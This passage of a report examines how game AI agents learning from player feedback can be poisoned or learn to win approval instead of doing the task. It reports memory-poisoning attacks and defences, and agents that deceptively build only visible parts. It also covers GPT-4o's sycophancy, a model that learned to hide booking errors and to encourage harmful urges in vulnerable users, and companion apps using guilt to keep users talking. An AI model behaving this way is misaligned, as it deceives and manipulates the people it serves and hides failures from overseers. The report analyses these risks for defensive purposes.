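### Recording who taught what

The user-based filters need a record of who gave each lesson. For BlenderBot, such a filter helped only modestly. Where paid reviewers were unanimous, a judge model trained on 94,428 user ratings agreed with them 80.7% of the time, and removing ratings from suspicious users raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 ratings from paid reviewers instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised that to 89.2%. A studio with a limited budget might therefore gain more by paying trusted people to check a sample of lessons than by improving its filter.

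Keeping the record hardly slows learning, but using it does, because the agent loses some honest lessons and, if new players have to earn trust first, learns from them later. In the test with helpers only, per-user removal raised the classifier's error rate from 4% to 6%, while the soft score did not raise it.

### Testing before release

A developer can retrain the agent, test it on unseen tasks, and release it only if it passes. General tests catch broad damage well but often miss a targeted lesson. In the LLM Hypnosis experiments, scores on a general knowledge test stayed around 60% while the model adopted the false claims about the invented animal. The memory attacks by Dong and colleagues lowered average performance on unrelated medical and shopping requests by less than two percentage points.

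The test set therefore needs questions about whatever an attacker would want to change, such as who may open a chest or what the agent says about other players. Developers also have to keep adding to it. BlenderBot's original safety filter did much better on established tests than on messages from real users, where it scored 51.4 out of 100 at detecting unsafe ones. After training on the deployment data, it scored 98.4.

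Testing delays every lesson until the next release. This adds little delay for an agent that learns through its weights, because it has to wait for retraining anyway. Cursor already fits its tests into each retraining cycle. For an agent with a written memory, the delay would remove the main advantage of writing a lesson down, which is that the agent can use it immediately. A game might therefore make a new entry available at once to the player who taught it, and test the entry before sharing it with others.

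### Undoing lessons

Many AI assistants let users view their stored memories and delete suspicious ones, which Microsoft recommends doing regularly. Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because the memory system can carry a planted instruction into other entries. When MemoryDojo tested the adapted wording, agents retrieved the planted instruction in some later tasks, and between 37% and 63% of those tasks involved entries that the memory system had written or changed after the instruction was planted. To remove a lesson completely, the system has to record which entries each new or changed one came from.

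Being able to undo lessons does not slow learning until the developer has to do it, but then much of what the game learned can be lost. If the developer discovers on Friday that someone poisoned the game's shared memory on Monday, restoring Monday's copy also deletes four days of lessons from honest players. Removing only the attacker's contributions loses less, but still leaves fewer lessons to learn from. In the study by Ju and colleagues, even perfect removal of the ordinary trolls' data left an error rate of 8%, twice the rate with helpers only.

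An agent that learns by updating its weights doesn't store each lesson as a separate entry that can be deleted, so the developer has to go back to a version from before the attack and train it again without the attackers' lessons. For the CerealBar agent, that would mean retraining all ten of its networks.

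## Agents that learn to win approval instead of doing the task

Players can teach an agent the wrong thing even when they rate it honestly. They judge it by what they can see and how it makes them feel, so an agent that learns from their approval may learn to make a good impression. Doing the task well is usually the best way to make one, but approval is not a reliable sign of success when players cannot see the result or when they enjoy a worse one more.

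Suppose an agent completes its task with probability *p*. The player approves with probability *a* after a success and *b* after a failure, so the expected approval is

*A* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If *a* and *b* were fixed, with *a* larger than *b*, the agent could win more approval only by succeeding more often. But the agent can also raise *b* by failing in ways that players do not notice or do not mind.

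In this invented example, an agent has ten minutes to build a house. If it tries to build the whole house, it finishes 60% of the time and otherwise leaves a gap that anyone can see. If it builds only the front, it finishes 95% of the time, and the house then looks complete from the street. Players approve of any house that looks finished to them, but some check the back first.

| Players who check the back | Approval for trying to build the whole house | Approval for building only the front |
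|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 95% |
| 20% | 60% | 76% |
| 40% | 60% | 57% |
| 60% | 60% | 38% |

An agent that builds only the fronts of houses wins more approval than one that tries to build whole houses if fewer than 37% of players check the back. Collecting more ratings from the same players would not help, because the agent would only learn more reliably that fronts are enough.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when people see only part of what an agent does, training on their feedback will, under certain conditions, produce one or both of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the agent makes its performance look better than it is, as with the house front. In "overjustification", it makes an extra effort to impress people, for example by showing the player every finished wall when it could be building the next one. If developers know what the person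 could see, they can sometimes work out from the feedback what the person wants, but in other realistic cases the feedback remains ambiguous.

### What a satisfied rater can miss

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed at the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that the raters found satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating was essentially no evidence that the agent had succeeded.

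An AI judge that also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions did better. It judged a larger set of conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed. The human raters only read the conversations, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that a refund had not arrived. A player would also discover the missing back wall, but perhaps only after pressing the approval button.

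Automatic checks, by contrast, can miss what a person wanted. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users from different backgrounds, who asked web-browsing agents to do the same 74 tasks. One user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it, so the automatic check recorded a failure, but the simulated user gave it five out of five. Even when agents met every requirement on the checklist, these users gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time. Developers who replace approval with a checklist therefore lose information about whether users were satisfied.

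### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy".

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also changed how the model used memory and trained it on newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but the company did not report a test that removed only the new ratings.

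The update had passed its standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that the company had just added to the training.

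OpenAI completed the release by Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to invite volunteers to test some updates early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

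Ratings may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that found sycophancy in models before they had learned from human feedback, though another researcher could not reproduce this with OpenAI's models. It also describes an analysis of Anthropic's training data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Feedback could therefore strengthen a tendency a model already has.

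### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this kind of training could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. It talked to users simulated by language models, who gave a thumbs up to especially good conversations and a thumbs down to especially bad ones. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

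In one scenario, a user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to continue as if there had been no error, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another scenario, users told the model about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made some of these users approve when the model encouraged the urge, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

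An example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 2% of players approve of harmful advice 90% of the time and of good advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful advice 10% of the time. If the agent had to treat all players alike, good advice would get 79% approval and harmful advice about 12%. If it can recognise the 2%, it gets the most approval by giving harmful advice only to them, which raises its overall approval to 80.2%. A developer who watched only the average would see a gain of 1.2 percentage points and have no reason to worry.

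Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the drug scenario and others like it, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without this remedy, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

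The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show how many real people would do so. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify such people if they exist. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviours. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so they are harder to target individually than users. A game companion that remembers months of play with the same person would have far more information about them than a short background description provides.

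### What real users reward

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes how the company learned from heart emojis, reports a live comparison of three versions of its chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to a prediction of whether a reply would receive a heart. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

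| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart when they ended a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye too early, in one case in reply to a greeting. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts were rare, so the 28% increase only raised the share of replies that received one from 0.1% to 0.128%. The helpfulness scores came from a separate model trained on expert ratings, not on whether users got what they needed.

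Real users also approve of some conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance because Claude confirmed a persecution story or wrote all of the user's messages in a romantic dispute. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

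Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief because of the conversation. They were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice, often because those users already regretted it. Users seem to give a thumbs down for harm they have noticed. These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither encouraged nor discouraged risky replies much. Careful training signals may therefore be safer than raw ratings.

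*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Training a model on these ratings would therefore have rewarded sycophancy.

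### When the game keeps score

The simplest way for a cooperative game to reduce the problem is to use a score that the agent cannot fake. In Minecraft, AssistanceZero earned points by placing blocks that matched the player's plan, so an agent that built only the front of a house would have earned points only for the front.

A developer can also combine approval with a score. Suppose 20% of players check the back of the house, so building only the front wins 76% approval and trying to build the whole house wins 60%. The developer adds a bonus of *w* for a complete house. Trying to build the whole house now earns 0.6 + 0.6*w* on average, which is more than 0.76 if *w* is above about 0.27. With a smaller bonus, the agent keeps building only the front. OpenAI suspects a similar imbalance in GPT-4o, with the main reward signal still present but too weak.

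Players also judge more carefully when they have something to lose. If monsters come through the missing wall at night, players will start checking the back of the house, and once more than 37% of them check, the agent no longer gains by building only the front. In CerealBar, where leader and agent shared a score, approval and scores rose together over the eleven rounds. But those leaders were paid workers who could watch nearly everything the agent did. A game could make ratings more informative by asking for them the next morning, when players know whether the house kept the monsters out.

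These protections are weaker in free building, where no automatic check can measure whether the agent built what the player had in mind. An agent that is bad at building bridges could persuade a player not to cross the river, much as the model in the booking experiment discouraged travel. A score also doesn't measure most of what a companion says. If the agent praises a poor plan and the pair then lose, the player may blame the monsters rather than the agent's advice.

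### When the maker profits from attachment

Some games earn money from the time players spend in them or from players' attachment to a character. A behaviour that keeps players from logging off can then benefit the company while being bad for them. The closest evidence comes from companion apps, whose users chat with AI characters as friends or partners.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps after short conversations. In the five apps that depended on engagement for revenue, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking, such as guilt or a hint about a secret. The sixth, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this. The rate among the five ranged from 13.5% to 59%, so profit cannot be the whole explanation. The audit could not show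 whether the characters had learned these replies from users' reactions, copied them from other text or followed their designers' instructions.

The tactics kept people talking in a controlled experiment with 1,161 adults. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after the chatbot said an ordinary goodbye, and 3.6 after it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. A company that trained its characters to prolong conversations would therefore reward replies that people did not enjoy.

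Affection may prolong conversations too. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are also correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up romance. In Meta's test, the largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses most like talking to a game character.

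A character trained to be warm may also become less truthful. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that this training raised models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief.

In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactics that kept people talking also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to leave the app for good, so a studio that checked whether players were still there after several months might avoid the crudest ones. But the number of players who return is also a poor measure of whether a character is good for them. Meta found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A companion trained to bring players back could therefore learn much the same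 behaviour as one trained to collect hearts.
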